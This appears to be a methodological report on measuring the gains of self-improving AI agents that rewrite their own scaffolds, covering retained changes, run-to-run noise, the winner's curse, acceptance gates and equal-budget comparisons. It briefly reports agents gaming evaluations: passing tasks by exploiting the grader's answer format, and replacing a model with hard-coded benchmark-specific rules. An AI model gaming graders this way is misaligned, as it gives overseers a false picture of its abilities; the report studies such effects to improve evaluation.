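# Tracing the gains of self-improving AI agents to the changes they keep

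## Self-modifying agents and what it means to retain a change

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To let it fix a bug in a code repository or look something up on the web, developers have to wrap it in software that provides standing instructions, tools it can call, notes it can reread, and a control program that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. This software is the *scaffold* (many papers call it a harness), and a model together with its scaffold is an *agent*. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of their own scaffold, keep the new version, and use it for later tasks. These agents often score higher after such changes, and this is usually called self-improvement or self-evolution.

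Most of this work leaves the model itself unchanged. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe an agent as a pair, the model's parameters and the scaffold, and hold the parameters fixed. Their scaffold is a source-code repository, so the agent modifies itself by editing the code that runs it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, sort 108 methods, 75 of them from 2026, by the part each one mainly changes. Fifty-one change memory, skills, tools or context; 43 change the control code, the order of work or the division of labour among several agents; and only 14 retrain the model.

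A person can read a scaffold edit, delete it and put it back, which is a large part of why we can hope to trace these agents' gains to their sources. Changes made by retraining can't be isolated this way because they are spread over a vast number of parameters.

### One round, step by step

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one full round from the system of the same name. The tasks were 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that take several steps of searching, reading and arithmetic. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the *solver*, which does the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the *editor*, which rewrites the solver's scaffold. Because the solver and editor are different models, this is self-improvement in a slightly loose sense.

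The solver attempts every question twice, and the software stores a trace of each attempt, recording what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. One pass over the 103 questions produces about 10 million tokens of traces, too much for the editor to read at once, so a summarising step reduces them to a short account of each task with the outcome, the kind of failure and the evidence for it. The agent solved 74.8% of the questions going into round 10, down from 77.7% before a harmful edit in round 9.

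In the traces, every attempt to open a Wikipedia page had returned zero characters, because the existing tool loaded pages in a browser that timed out on Wikipedia's new front end. This problem could not have been diagnosed from a score alone, since a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model reasoned badly or read an empty page.

The editor then wrote a new tool, WikiTextFetch, which requests plain text through Wikipedia's API. It retrieved 10,529 characters for an article where the browser had retrieved none. The editor added a sentence to the instructions telling the solver to try this tool first for Wikipedia articles, and removed the harmful edit by restoring the round 8 configuration. It also had to file a manifest listing the changed files, the tasks that should now pass (it named seven), and what would appear in the traces if the change took effect, in this case at least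 one call to WikiTextFetch.

Whether the edit is kept depends on the editor model's judgement and on fixed checks. Acting as critic, the editor model compares each candidate's manifest with the traces, and here it rejected a rival candidate that merely undid round 9. The final decision rests on the fixed checks, which require that new code runs and that the candidate still solves every task the agent solved before. If a candidate fails, the old scaffold stays; if it passes, the next round starts from the new one. This edit passed, and the score rose to 79.6%, a net gain of five questions.

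WikiTextFetch probably accounts for less than the full 4.9-point gain. Restoring the round-8 configuration might by itself have recovered the roughly three questions lost in round 9, and the gain over the earlier peak is two questions. In the following round, Chen and colleagues also found that the agent had passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting regularities in the format the grader accepts, without really retrieving the answer. The editor later added a guard against this. However, five of the seven tasks named in the manifest did flip to solved, which is decent evidence that the edit worked roughly as its author predicted.

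Other systems differ mainly in how they decide whether to keep or reject a change. Ren and colleagues use the term evaluate-and-select for the common pattern of running candidates on benchmark tasks and using the results to choose which versions to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this when it picks parents from an archive of agents. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs. Their own system, ELITE, avoids those runs. It makes several independent edits to the same parent, reads the resulting code, and reimplements the compatible ideas as one new version. That version replaces the parent if it compiles, imports correctly and passes short tests of its tool calls and main control flow. These checks filter out broken agents but don't measure whether a working version is better or worse than its parent.

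### Better answers, working notes and inherited changes

An agent that gets a failing test to pass on its third try may have improved only its answer. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a model revise its own output in a loop. AlphaEvolve searches over candidate algorithms and ends with a better program for the problem at hand. Both methods improve the output but leave the agent unchanged when it starts the next problem.

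Notes and tools that an agent makes during a task are a less clear case of retained change, because they change the agent mainly for the benefit of that task. Reflexion stores the model's explanation of why an attempt failed and gives it to the model for the next attempt at the same problem. Live-SWE-agent writes small tools while it works on a software issue, then uses and revises them in the remaining steps.

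SWE-Exp draws lessons from finished repair attempts, including failed ones, and stores them in a bank that the agent consults on later issues. The agent therefore starts a new task with lessons retained from earlier ones.

Zhou and colleagues use four criteria to decide what counts as a self-evolving coding agent, and a system has to meet all of them:

1. **Update target.** The change affects an identifiable part of the agent. A repair to the program the agent is working on does not count.
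2. **Update source.** The system generates the change itself, from coding experience and feedback such as test results or traces.
3. **Update reuse.** The agent retains the change and actually uses it in later coding work, within the same task or in another one. Storage alone is not enough.
4. **Capability improvement.** Reuse makes the agent more capable, reliable or efficient, and a comparison with the agent before the update, under comparable conditions, supports this.

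AlphaEvolve fails at the update target, because what it changes is the task program. (Nothing about the search method itself causes the failure. The same search pointed at an agent's own control code would get past this criterion.)

Live-SWE-agent changes its tools in response to command and test feedback, then uses the changed tools. Zhou and colleagues list a rise from 70.6% to 75.4% for it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues that an agent solves by making the project's hidden tests pass. If that comparison is fair, Live-SWE-agent meets all four criteria, but only because the reuse criterion accepts reuse within a single task. That is too loose for studying what an agent carries forward. A *retained change* will therefore mean an edit to the scaffold that is still present when the agent starts later tasks. This excludes tools that disappear when the issue closes, however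 much they helped.

SWE-Exp clearly meets the first three criteria, and its retained lessons also fit the narrower definition. Capability improvement is harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues' table of results gives only SWE-Exp's final score, 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which isn't enough to work out what the lessons contributed. Of the 27 methods in that table, 12 have a before-and-after pair or a stated gain and 15 have only a final score, though the original papers may contain the missing comparisons. An agent can also retain changes without any demonstrated gain from them. For example, CTIM-Rover added memories from earlier tasks to an existing repair agent, AutoCodeRover, but did not outperform it. Its developers think distracting memories were a likely cause.

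An agent can use a retained item without behaving any differently. A retrieved memory may repeat what the model could already see, and a skill may recommend the step the agent would have taken anyway. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the old and new agents at the same decision point by the total variation distance between their action probabilities, which is 0 when the two behave identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the only options are to run the tests or to edit a file, and the old agent runs the tests with probability 0.3 and the new one with probability 0.8, the distance is 0.5. This distance measures how much the agent's behavior changed, not whether it solves more tasks. The logged call to WikiTextFetch is weaker evidence than a difference in action probabilities, because it shows only that the solver used the tool.

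### The carried-forward gain

The notation here is home-made. Let

$$S(M, C, D, b)$$

be the expected score of model *M* with scaffold *C* on tasks drawn from *D*, when the agent gets a budget *b* of attempts, computation and feedback. The expectation runs over the draw of tasks and over the randomness of the agent's own runs. Write *C*₀ for the scaffold at the start and *C*ₜ for the version the developers keep after *T* rounds. The carried-forward gain is then

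$$G = S(M, C_T, D_{\text{new}}, b) - S(M, C_0, D_{\text{new}}, b).$$

Only the scaffold differs between the two terms. *D*ₙₑw contains tasks whose results were never shown to the editor or used to choose among versions. Zhou and colleagues use a similar formula for a single update, subtracting the old agent's performance from the new agent's on the same tasks at a common budget. When these differences are added up over the whole run, the intermediate versions cancel, leaving *G*. As the experimental control, they call for a frozen agent that receives the same observations, tools, budget and chances to repair its work but does not retain the update.

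A published gain is often a different quantity. It may compare a later version's best measured score with the first version's score on the tasks that guided the search, sometimes with a larger budget or another model on one side. *HarnessX* is a useful example because it discloses most of these details. Its headline figure is an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across 15 solver-benchmark pairings. The largest single gain was 44.0 points, for the small model Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks.

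Scores vary from run to run, so even if a dozen versions of equal ability take the same test, one of them will get the highest score, and a paper that reports that score is partly reporting luck. Chen and colleagues report the highest score over as many as 15 rounds. With GPT-5.4 as solver on 55 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the agent rose from 45.5% to 63.6% in round 3 but was down to 50.9% by round 5, so the gain is 18.2 points at round 3 and 5.4 at round 5. They attribute the fall to harmful later edits, which may well be right, but a lucky peak would produce a similar curve. They estimate that the 95% interval around a single score on 103 questions is about ±8.5 points, which is more than the entire gain of round 10. Scoring the chosen version on new runs would remove the luck that went into choosing it.

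An editor that reads failures on 103 questions can write a scaffold that suits those questions in particular. The remedy is to test the scaffold on *held-out tasks*, but it is easy to misjudge which tasks are held out. Suppose a team has 100 software issues. The editor learns from 60 of them, the team uses another 20 to pick the best of several candidates, and nobody touches the last 20 until the end. Only the last 20 are held out, because the team used results on the middle 20 to choose the winner, even though the editor never saw them. Zhou and colleagues add that a random split is weak when issues from one repository share files and tests, and prefer to separate tasks by repository, date or family of defect.

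Chen and colleagues evolved and scored their agents on the same tasks, and they list the lack of a held-out test among their limitations. Overfitting is less of a concern for ELITE, because no task result of an evolved candidate guided the edits. Ren and colleagues report a rise from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository repair tasks. Held-out tasks can still miss an edit that exploits the format a grader accepts, since new questions marked by the same grader may reward the same exploit.

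**Extra attempts.** *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Take 100 tasks, of which an agent always solves 60 and solves each of the other 40 one time in four. Its pass@1 is 70%. Its pass@2 is 77.5%, with no change to the agent at all. When researchers have run *n* attempts on a task and *c* of them succeeded, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is

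$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

so one success in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 1/4 and a pass@2 of 1/2.

Chen and colleagues use pass@2 both before and after evolution, so extra attempts do not explain their gains. Extra computation might explain some of them. After evolution the agent used about 25% fewer tokens per task on GAIA but about 60% more on the household tasks, where longer work alone might have produced some of the improvement. Pass@2 also makes their check for lost abilities less sensitive. If the solver's chance of success on a task falls from 0.9 to 0.6 per attempt, its chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 0.99 to 0.84, and the check will usually still record the task as solved.

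In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B while the editor was rewriting its scaffold. The agent reached 41.7% on GAIA, compared with 37.4% for scaffold edits alone and 20.3% at the start. The full 21.4-point gain can't be attributed to the scaffold, because the model changed too. The 4.3-point difference between the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because once the model changes, the agent fails in different ways and the editor writes different edits. Running the final scaffold with the original model would isolate the scaffold's effect. The same problem arises when a team upgrades its model halfway through a project and compares the agent's performance before and after.

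These effects can pile up. The following numbers are invented, and each row keeps the corrections of the rows above it.

| Comparison | Original scaffold | Kept scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Fresh runs of both versions | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Original model in both | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Same number of attempts | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
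| Held-out tasks | 48% | 53% | 5 points |

The carried-forward gain in this example is 5 points. Making the corrections in a different order could change the size of each one, since a new tool may help one model more than another, but the final gain would still be 5 points. A correction can also increase the gain, for example if luck inflated the first version's score or if a retained tool is more useful on new tasks than on the old ones.

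*G* covers all the retained changes together. To find out which of them matter, researchers use an *ablation*, in which they add or remove one part, keep everything else the same and measure the difference. For round 10, this would mean running the round-8 scaffold with and without WikiTextFetch and its line of instructions, on the same questions with the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the pipeline that writes the edits, replacing its four stages with a single agent running the same model. GAIA accuracy was 86.4% instead of 87.4%, a difference well within the noise. An ablation result also depends on what else is in the scaffold, as Zhou and colleagues point out for skills. If two tools do the same job, removing either one may not affect accuracy, even though removing both may lower it a lot.

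## Random variation and the choice of the best version

The carried-forward gain is the difference between two expected scores, which no one can observe directly. Developers run the agent and count the tasks it solves, but another run of the same agent would probably give a slightly different count.

### Why repeated runs disagree

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts at the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings was run ten times with nothing changed between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A gain of two or three points, measured with one run of each version, could therefore easily be luck.

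Some of the randomness is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs still differ at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable token. This is because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny error can decide between two nearly tied tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found no less variation at temperature zero than at the usual settings.

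An agent rereads what it has written, so one different token can change its next command, what it sees as a result, and everything it does after that. On an issue from the Django web framework, two temperature-zero runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in a place that broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and fixed the issue. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on the same test.

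Most of the variation comes from borderline tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent produced the same result every time on 16 of 32 test points (15 passes and one failure) and mixed results on the other 16. Newer models vary too. In three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Its lead was large enough that it still came first among eight agents in every round, but the gaps between versions of one agent are usually much smaller.

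### The best of twenty equal versions

Imagine that an editor writes 20 versions of an agent and none of the edits does anything. Every version has a true success rate of 50%, and each makes one attempt at 100 tasks. If the attempts are independent coin flips, the standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59.3%. A paper that compares this with the starting agent's 50% reports a gain of more than nine points from 20 useless edits. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It grows slowly with the number of versions: the multiplier is 1.03 for four versions, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100.

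The 5-point figure is too high if all the versions run the same tasks. Write *p*ᵢ for the chance of solving task *i* and *p̄* for the average over tasks. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big] + \operatorname{var}(p_i).$$

The first term on the right is luck within the runs, and the second is luck in which tasks were chosen for the test. An easy set of tasks raises all 20 equal scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. If the agent always solves 35 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 35 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 30, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation between runs is only 2.7 points and the expected best score drops to 55.1%. Real agents show the same reduction. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% on 500 issues with one scaffold. Independent coin flips at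 that rate would give a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but the ten runs gave 1.1.

For HarnessX, the interval of ±8.5 points around a GAIA score corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the 15 versions, one per round, were equally good, the best score would exceed their true accuracy by about 7.5 points. The excess would be smaller if part of the interval reflects the choice of questions, because all rounds used the same ones.

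Usually the versions do differ, and then the top score is part ability and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the proportions. If true abilities have standard deviation *s* and the independent noise in each score has standard deviation *e*, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average version is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

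If true quality and measurement error have standard deviations (*s* and *e*) of 5 points each, the top scorer among 20 versions is expected to score 13.2 points above the mean. Only 6.6 of those points reflect better quality, and the rest come from measurement error. Picking the top scorer is therefore sensible, but its score overstates how good it is.

They then tested the theory on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, reused set of questions. They measured the instruction's accuracy separately on 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting; with 256, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. For edits kept in the first generation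 with 16 questions, the formula (adjusted for the fact that the loop keeps only apparent gains) predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the observed 9.1, but the formula missed by several points in individual settings.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Say the old version solves 50% of tasks and the new one 55%, and each makes *n* independent attempts. The standard error of the measured difference is

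$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4975}{n}}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.4975}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

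attempts per version, or about 3,120 for the pair.

Pairing the results by task can reduce the number of attempts needed. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails provide information about the difference between them. If *q* is the share of such tasks, 0.4975 in the formula becomes *q* − 0.05². When the two outcomes on a task are unrelated, *q* is 0.5 and nothing changes. But suppose only the new version succeeds on 12.5% of tasks, and only the old one succeeds on 7.5%. Then *q* is 0.2, and 620 tasks are enough, or 1,240 attempts in all. If *q* is 0.1, about 306 tasks are enough.

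Few benchmarks have 620 tasks, so developers run the same tasks repeatedly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation in their data, detecting a 5-point improvement on 500 issues takes two runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent. Repetition makes the scores on those 500 issues more precise, but it can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to suit one version.

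### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to choose the best version, discard the score it was chosen on, and run both it and the starting version again. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had picked the best of 15 generations on a set of programming problems, using one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The chosen version scored 73.3% when it was selected and 53.3% when it was run again, a loss of three tasks.

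Running the first and current versions on fresh tasks also removes the advantage a version gets from happening to suit the selection tasks. This matters more when the solver behaves almost deterministically. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions, the estimates were no longer biased on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A confidence interval shows that uncertainty without further attempts.

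Correcting the winner's estimated value does not improve the original choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that different methods suit correcting that estimate and picking the truly best option. To choose better, developers have to measure the candidates more accurately beforehand.

Testing all the candidates creates another problem, because 20 useless versions tested at the 5% level will produce one false success on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 versions, each result must exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the number of attempts needed per version from 1,560 to about 2,970. A single fresh test of the winner doesn't need this correction.

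The table prices these options for the 20 versions above, whose search already used 2,000 attempts.

| Remedy | Further attempts | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh run of the winner and the start | 200 | No selection bias, but a 95% interval of about ±14 points |
| Independent trials of the winner and the start | 3,120 | 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain |
| Paired trials, outcomes differing on 20% of tasks | 1,240 | The same |
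| Corrected tests of all 20 versions against the start | about 62,000 | The same chance for each version that is 5 points better |
| A required margin of two standard errors on existing scores | 0 | Few false gains, but most real 5-point gains fail too |

An agent that keeps editing itself has no fixed number of versions, so an error budget can't be divided equally among them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead gives round *k* a share of the budget proportional to 1/(*k* log²(*k*+1)). The shares never total more than the budget, however long the run lasts. But round 20 gets roughly 1/390 of what round 1 got, so a late edit needs much stronger evidence than an early one.

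### Acceptance gates inside the loop

Chance affects every decision to keep an edit, as well as the final report. The usual rule is to keep an edit if the score goes up. According to *Masked Erosion* (2026), this rule accepts a scaffold identical to its parent with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the probability of a tie. If ties occur one time in ten, the rule accepts about nine of 20 useless edits. A stricter rule splits the tasks in half and keeps an edit only if the score rises on at least one half and falls on neither. It still accepts an identical scaffold up to a third of the time.

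*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the keep-if-better rule with a betting game. The old and new versions answer the same questions. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and halves whenever only the old version is right. The loop keeps the edit if the stake reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins or ten wins and a loss. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test can safely stop as soon as it does. In one experiment, stopping early let *PACE* use 1,712 paired problems where keep-if-better used 2,080.

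In runs with small Qwen models and no large improvement available, the keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and in a separate check 72–100% of them didn't help. The betting gate accepted almost none. Its 5% limit on the chance of a false acceptance applies to each candidate separately, so a long run can still accept edits that don't help. Hu and Tang add that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the same questions across generations, invalidates even this guarantee.

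### The Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity study

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), the first version of what became *HarnessBank*, criticises a group of recent systems, including HarnessX, for typically counting the highest pass rate over many rounds as their result, usually without using held-out tasks.

In the study's main experiments the solver is Qwen3.6-27B and the editor is Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the patches but doesn't judge them. Fixed code runs the tasks and does the statistics, and an archive keeps the best scaffold for each combination of the part edited and the kind of failure addressed (the "quality-diversity" of the title). A candidate first makes one attempt at 15 to 30 tasks with uncertain outcomes, where only clear losers drop out. The rest make three attempts at every training task and face three gates:

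1. **Validity.** If a sandbox crashes or a grader times out, the code reruns the attempt up to twice. A task that still can't run counts as zero.
2. **Activation.** The patch has to log that it actually ran. One patch on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had a higher average score than the original scaffold without ever having fired.
3. **Significance.** For each task the code subtracts the old scaffold's success rate from the new one's. The mean of these differences, divided by its standard error, gives *z*, which must be at least 1.96.

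The first version of the study required statistical significance only for the gains it reported. A candidate could become a parent just by beating the original scaffold's average over three attempts. *HarnessBank* describes the significance test as part of the screening.

This measurement requires many attempts. Testing seven candidates on 154 web-research questions took 3,231. The developers cut this to 1,078 by reusing results from each candidate's ancestors, and they reached the same keep-or-drop decision on all seven.

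After the search, the best scaffold on the training tasks and the original one run once on held-out tasks, the sealed test (again with three attempts per task). Luo and colleagues report these gains, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Training gain | Sealed-test gain |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| LiveCode | 21.0 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| BrowseComp+ | 16.1 | 13.9 |
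| GDPval | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| AppWorld | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| SWE-bench | 13.9 | 5.1 |

The first six test gains are statistically significant. The SWE-bench gain is not (*z* = 0.78), because the test had only 26 tasks. With the same spread between tasks, about 335 tasks would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.1 points. Five of the seven test gains are smaller than the training gains, as expected when the best version is chosen by its training score.

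Luo and colleagues apply no correction for the number of candidates, since only one evolved scaffold per benchmark reaches the sealed test. That is right for each benchmark on its own. Across seven benchmarks, a Bonferroni correction would lower the cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.007, and the weakest of the six results, at *p* = 0.033, would miss it. Six successes out of seven would still be very unlikely by chance. A bigger worry is that an unchanged scaffold's score shifted by about 9 points when the developers reran it on AppWorld. Task-by-task differences won't reveal a problem that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, so alternating runs of the old and new scaffolds would be safer. The AppWorld gain is well above 9 points, but some of the other gains are about that size.

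The first version also estimates that a gate based on a single run would credit a neutral change about 60% of the time. This is above the theoretical limit of one half for identical scaffolds, perhaps because the developers compared candidates with one fixed baseline. If that baseline had an unlucky run, more than half of neutral changes will beat it.

### What a strict gate loses

Suppose the versions of an agent before and after an edit are tested on the same 100 tasks, and their outcomes differ on 20% of them. A rule that keeps the edit only if the score rises by at least 1.96 standard errors will keep a useless edit 2.5% of the time, a real 5-point improvement only about 20% of the time, and a real 1-point improvement about 4% of the time. An agent that could have improved through many small steps will therefore improve very little under this rule. A keep-if-better rule, which keeps any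 edit that raises the score, would keep about 87% of the 5-point improvements, but also nearly half of the useless edits.

On Terminal-Bench, the eventual winner had *z* = 1.60 on 53 training tasks, so a strict gate would have rejected a scaffold that later gained 9.3 points on the sealed test. ZayxShawn's gate also missed part of the gain when the available improvement was smaller. It captured 14 of a possible 18 points, while keep-if-better captured all 18 but with harmful edits along the way.

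How strict the gate should be depends on the editor. Hu and Tang derive the best margin for a single generation with independent noise. If proposed edits change the true score by μ on average, with standard deviation *s*, and the measurement noise is *e*, the loop should accept the top candidate when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau = -\mu \, e^2 / s^2.$$

If the noise is 4.4 points and edits lower the score by 2 points on average and vary by 4, the margin is 2.4 points, far below two standard errors. If edits lower the score by 5 points on average and vary by only 2, the margin is 24 points and the loop should accept almost none of them. *SAGE* (2026) also makes strictness adjustable, with a looser gate for tasks that have exact checks and a stricter one for noisy tasks.

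Over whole runs, however, none of the gates that Hu and Tang tested beat keep-if-better on held-out accuracy, possibly because reusing a test set already requires candidates to clear a margin. A version that wins by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat that score rather than the version's true accuracy. This blocks some bad edits and perhaps some good ones.

An edit can also be worth keeping for what it makes possible later. On BrowseComp+, a patch that recovers from runaway reasoning gained 6.1 points in training and a patch that checks the final answer gained 9.8, while together they gained 16.1. A loop that kept only the better patch could not have combined them. Some versions that score low also have strong descendants. *DarwinX* (Dai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a very precise gate can stop a lineage from changing before complementary versions appear.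 Its system admits an edit if the total gain is positive and losses on individual tasks stay within a limit, then retests the edit before it can become a parent. Versions that fail remain in the archive, where a later merge can still use an edit that solved a task no other version could.

An ablation on Terminal-Bench 2 gives some support to the case for leniency. When Luo and colleagues removed the significance test from their loop, the final agent scored 45.4%, the same as with the test. However, two useless patches entered the archive, and false signs of progress kept the search going to its 20-round limit, whereas the search with the test had stopped after ten rounds.

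## A better agent compared with more attempts at equal budget

An agent's score can rise by a statistically significant margin even if the agent hasn't improved, because an editing loop runs the solver on the same tasks every round, and each extra attempt is another chance to solve a task.

Take an unchanged agent that solves a particular task 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent and a test can tell which ones succeeded, the chance of at least one success in five is

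$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

Five rounds of scaffold evolution also give the agent five attempts at each task. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the editor only copies passing solutions into the scaffold's notes. In the next round, the agent repeats those solutions and solves about 83% of the tasks on its first attempt. Its pass@1 on the search tasks has nearly tripled, but it still solves only 30% of new tasks of the same difficulty, because the whole gain came from repeated sampling.

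The 83% success rate depends on having a checker to identify a correct answer. Without one, picking one of the five answers at random brings the success rate back to 30%. For questions with short answers, the agent can take a majority vote, which helps when the right answer is more common than any one wrong answer. For longer work, such as a change to a repository, the model usually has to judge its own attempts.

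### Which budget to hold equal

Developers spend compute on the search that produces an evolved scaffold and again on every later task, where the new scaffold may call the model more often than the old one did. The budget *b* in the formula for the carried-forward gain covers only the compute spent on later tasks.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, compare the original and evolved scaffolds at an equal number of model calls per task. If the evolved scaffold makes ten times as many calls, they run the original ten times and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. They attribute any part of the gain that the original recovers this way to extra computation. They also disable any benchmark-specific shortcuts they find in the evolved scaffold and attribute the resulting drop to overfitting. The remaining gain is an upper limit on general improvement, since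 they may have missed some shortcuts.

The analysis covered three evolution systems and eleven models in 25 combinations, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, extra computation explained 14% of the gain and overfitting 54%, which leaves at most 32% unexplained. The split varied a lot between benchmarks. On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied pool of ideas, extra computation explained between 49% and 100% of each significant gain. On SWE-bench, it never explained more than 23%.

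An equal running budget isn't enough on its own. In one of these runs, on ALFWorld's household tasks, the editor replaced the smallest model with a 503-line program of fixed rules that solved every search task without calling the model. No unchanged agent could match that on the same budget, but the rules include a lookup table of where 47 kinds of object are likely to be.

Other researchers fix the running budget in advance. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scores every version of an agent under the same budget. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve machine-learning code, the original code gets the same hardware, time limit and evaluator as the agent's version.

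The unit used to measure the budget also matters. An agent that criticises and rewrites its answer three times makes seven model calls, so counting that as one attempt understates the compute it used. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every token that seven reasoning methods generated and compared each method with majority voting that used the same number of tokens. None of the 36 comparisons reliably favoured the method, and ten reliably favoured voting. These were small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) answering maths questions, where voting is easy, so the result may not hold for large models doing long tasks. It still suggests that a method that beats a single attempt may be a poor use of the extra tokens.

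### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also count the search toward the budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They gave each of four methods five attempts per task and ran each method with and without access to the tasks' tests.

| Method | What it updates | Feedback without tests | What the tests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Nothing: the five attempts are independent | None until the end, when the model picks its best attempt | They pick a passing attempt |
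| Sequential refinement | The solution to one task | A summary of the previous attempt | Whether that attempt passed |
| Harness evolution | One scaffold shared by all tasks | Summaries of the attempts at all tasks under earlier scaffolds | Which attempts passed, and which scaffold scored best |
| Harness scaling | A separate scaffold for each task | The previous scaffold for that task and a summary of the attempt made with it | Whether that attempt passed |

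Only harness evolution produces something meant for reuse. Harness scaling also edits the scaffold, but for a single task, so its edits are not retained changes as this report uses the term.

For harness evolution the team used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a system whose developers had reported gains of their own. All four methods started from the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool was a command line, and each model edited its own scaffold. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has the same 89 tasks as version 2 but with repairs to 28 of them. Without tests, the methods solved these percentages of the tasks:

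| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Parallel sampling helped all three models, even though each had to judge its own attempts. Evolution helped two of them slightly but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points. Without tests, evolution has no score for choosing among scaffolds, so it uses the last one, even if the final round introduced a harmful edit.

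With tests, average pass@1 was 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for evolution, but the two figures measure different things. Parallel sampling's pass@1 is calculated after using the tests to select a passing attempt from five, so it is identical to its pass@5. Evolution's pass@1 comes from single attempts with the chosen scaffold. Its pass@5 is 79.0%, so the gap is 3 points when comparing pass@5, down from 12.3 for pass@1.

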